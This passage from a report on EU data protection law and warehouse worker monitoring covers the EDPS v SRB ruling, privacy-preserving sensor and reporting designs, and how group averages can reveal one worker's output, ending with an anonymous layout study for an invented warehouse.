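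Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three findings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data are not always personal data for the company that receives them; it depends on whether the company can reasonably identify anyone. The duty to inform people applies when the data are collected, so the SRB was bound by it even though the recipient saw only codes. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR has the same definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation.

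In the invented warehouse, wrist data labelled with codes could therefore be anonymous for the supplier but still personal data for the employer. The employer would still have to name the supplier in its notice to pickers. If the supplier also received the scan log or the ceiling video, it could work out who picker 47 is, and the wrist data would then be personal data for the supplier too. A contract that forbids the supplier from identifying pickers helps, but withholding the log is safer.

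In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because they could be used to identify someone. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion, quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, that the law should state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also opposed letting the Commission alone decide when coded data stop being personal.

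The member states took their side. The position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which it did not have at that time. Until the law changes, employers should apply the current definition as the court interprets it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has also drafted guidelines on anonymisation. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that they follow the same approach, under which data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

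### What each design removes and what it costs

Suppliers use "privacy-friendly" for designs that protect workers against quite different things.

| Design | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sampling study | Permanent monitoring | Individual data during the study, unless the design prevents it | May miss seasonal peaks |
| Group figures | Individual results in reports | Individual data in the system behind them | No individual feedback |
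| Processing on the device | Raw readings on the employer's servers | Whatever the device sends | Hard to check errors later |
| Silhouette or skeleton video | Faces and clothing | Body shape and way of moving | Loses detail about goods and surroundings |
| Random noise | Exact figures | Approximate figures | Large errors for small groups |
| Early deletion | Later searches | Live monitoring | Less evidence in a dispute |

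The cheapest version of a sampling study needs no sensors. An observer visits each aisle at random times and notes whether the picker there is walking or standing at a shelf, without recording who it is. If pickers walk for 40% of the time, about 370 independent observations would estimate that share to within five percentage points. Doing this for each of 12 aisles would take some 4,400 observations, or 37 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Pickers may behave differently when they know they are being monitored, whether by an observer or a sensor.

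MotionMiners, the company whose three-sensor set Nair and colleagues tested, sells process studies in which workers wear sensors for a limited period. It markets the results as anonymous, but in the laboratory a network could tell eight wearers of the set apart. The network had to be trained on labelled recordings of each person, which would not be possible if nobody wrote down who wore which set. Workers could still be identified if someone compared the location data from the sets with named scans. A works council should therefore ask MotionMiners or any similar supplier who holds the raw data and whether they can also open the scan log.

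A small program can recognise activities on the device itself, as happens on JD Logistics couriers' terminals. This protects a picker only if the information the device sends is harmless. If a wristband reports "Ana, 34 idle minutes" but deletes its raw readings, Ana loses the evidence she would need to contest that figure.

Skeleton video, which replaces each person with a moving stick figure, hides much more from a casual viewer than from software. Body positions recorded in a motion capture studio resemble a very precise skeleton video, and Nair and colleagues' network used them to identify 14 people correctly 97% of the time. Blurring faces would hide even less, since it leaves the rest of the body visible.

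The radar results in *MultiGait* suggest that a cruder sensor can be too inaccurate to recognise activities reliably and still identify people. Todt and colleagues also had the programs distinguish four kinds of walking, such as walking fast or with a crate, in people the programs had no data on. Depending on its position, radar was right only 31% to 65% of the time, compared with 91% to 94% for video. Yet radar could identify most of the walkers within a session. The programs were designed to recognise people, so software built to recognise activities would probably distinguish the kinds of walking better.

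A more promising method alters the sensor data to remove personal information while keeping what is useful. Nair and colleagues cite an experiment by Malekzadeh and colleagues, who passed phone motion data through a neural network trained to do this. Other software could then recognise 92% of activities correctly but identified the user less than 7% of the time. The experiment left out motionless activities, which matter in a warehouse. An employer would want to see the result repeated with picking data and tested against an attacker who knows how the data is altered.

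Differential privacy, the standard method of adding random noise, adds enough error to a published figure to hide any one person's contribution. The typical size of this error can be calculated in advance. Suppose individual rates can range from 0 to 150 items an hour. One picker can then change the average of a group of eight by up to 150 ÷ 8 = 18.75. At a common setting, the typical error is equally large, so a true average of 95 might appear as 76 or 114. In a group of 100, the typical error is only 1.5, so the method works well for a whole shift but badly for a small team.

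The software must also add the noise once and save the result. If it draws new noise each time someone opens the report, a manager can reload the page 100 times and average the figures, which reduces the error to roughly a tenth.

### Working out one picker's figure from two averages

Group figures can reveal an individual without any special software. Suppose Ana works in a team of eight pickers who average 95 items an hour. Her supervisor filters her out, and the other seven average 97, which means Ana picks 81.

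- Eight pickers at 95 make 8 × 95 = 760 items an hour.
- Seven pickers at 97 make 7 × 97 = 679 items an hour.
- Ana's rate is 760 − 679 = 81 items an hour.

Rounding gives little protection in a team this small. If both averages are rounded to whole numbers, Ana's rate could be between about 74 and 88, so the supervisor can still tell that she is well below the quota of 100.

A minimum group size of ten, like the one suggested earlier for the works agreement, would block both of these reports, but the same subtraction would still work in a slightly larger team. If 11 pickers average 95 and the ten without Ana average 96.4, the totals are 1,045 and 964, and the difference is again Ana's figure of 81. To prevent people from comparing overlapping groups, the software should report only on fixed groups and offer no filters.

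Published averages can also reveal a hidden one. Suppose the invented warehouse has zones with 46, 45 and nine pickers, and the software hides the smallest zone's average but publishes the other two and the average for all 100. Anyone can then calculate the hidden average by subtraction. Merging the small zone with a neighbour prevents this, provided that the software never reports the two separately.

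Overlapping reporting periods can also reveal one worker's output. A manager who can see one total for Monday to Friday and another for Monday to Saturday can work out Saturday's output. If only Ana worked that day, the figure is hers. If the system reports only fixed calendar weeks, the manager cannot isolate Saturday.

Averages over fixed weeks still allow a rough estimate of one picker's rate. If Ana is on holiday the following week, her supervisor can compare the team's average with and without her. But the other seven will not work at exactly the same pace in both weeks, and if their average changes by one item an hour, the estimate of Ana's rate shifts by seven. The estimate is therefore usually too imprecise to support a warning. The error grows with the size of the group, so with 100 pickers the same change would shift the estimate by 99.

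### A layout study for the invented warehouse

Suppose managers want to know why picks take longer in some of the 12 aisles. If pickers spend the time walking, the warehouse should move popular goods closer together. If they spend it at the shelf, the shelves are probably too crowded. Scans give only the total time between two items, so they cannot separate the two causes. The following study could do so without storing any individual's movements:

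- The study lasts ten shifts. On each shift, 20 of the 100 pickers take a sensor set from a box, and nobody records who took which.
- The software on the set recognises only "walking" and "not walking". There is no label for idle time.
- A location tag tells the set which aisle it is in. It records nothing in break areas, near the toilets or near the offices of worker representatives.
- When the shift ends, a base station adds the totals from all 20 sets together, stores only the sums and erases the sets.
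- The scanner system supplies the number of items picked in each aisle over the ten shifts, without log-ins or individual times.
- Managers receive one report at the end. It has no filters, and it merges any aisle that fewer than ten sets visited with a neighbouring aisle.

The sets produce 20 × 27,000 × 10 = 5.4 million labels, which the warehouse reduces to 24 sums, two for each aisle. Suppose the sets record 175,000 seconds of walking in aisle 3. They cover a fifth of the pickers, so the estimated walking time for all pickers in that aisle is 875,000 seconds. If the pickers took 62,500 items from the aisle, they walked for an average of 14 seconds per item.

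Suppose the warehouse then moves some goods, repeats the study and gets 12.5 seconds. The saving in aisle 3 is 2.6 hours per shift of 6,250 items. If the software missed 6% of the walking both times, as DaRA's network did in total, the estimated saving would be 2.4 hours, and the managers would make the same decision. They should still have an observer check the walking totals in a few aisles, because the error might differ between wide and narrow ones.

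The employer should compare this study with the 37 hours of observation described above. If an observer can answer the question well enough, the sensors may fail the necessity test. Data protection rules apply while the sets are recording, because a supervisor could see who is wearing one. Pickers therefore need a proper notice, and the works council is still entitled to a say. Only the sums are likely to be anonymous, and only if the base station erases everything else.

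Anonymous results can still lead to a higher quota. If the new layout saves 1.5 seconds per item across the building, the employer could raise the quota from 100 items an hour to 104, unless a works agreement rules this out.

The study cannot be used to coach individual workers, decide a bonus, settle a dispute about a 30-minute gap, send help to someone who is struggling now or guide an injured picker's return to work, because all of these require data about a known person. A supervisor who wants to help Ana has to watch her work, with her knowledge, or look at the weekly totals the scanner already provides.

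Removing identities has a disadvantage for workers too. The 24 sums cannot show whether older pickers walk further than their colleagues, or whether the software recognises the activities of a picker with a limp as accurately as everyone else's. To find out, the company doctor or an outside researcher would have to run a separate study with volunteers, record their age or disability, and keep the individual results from their managers.
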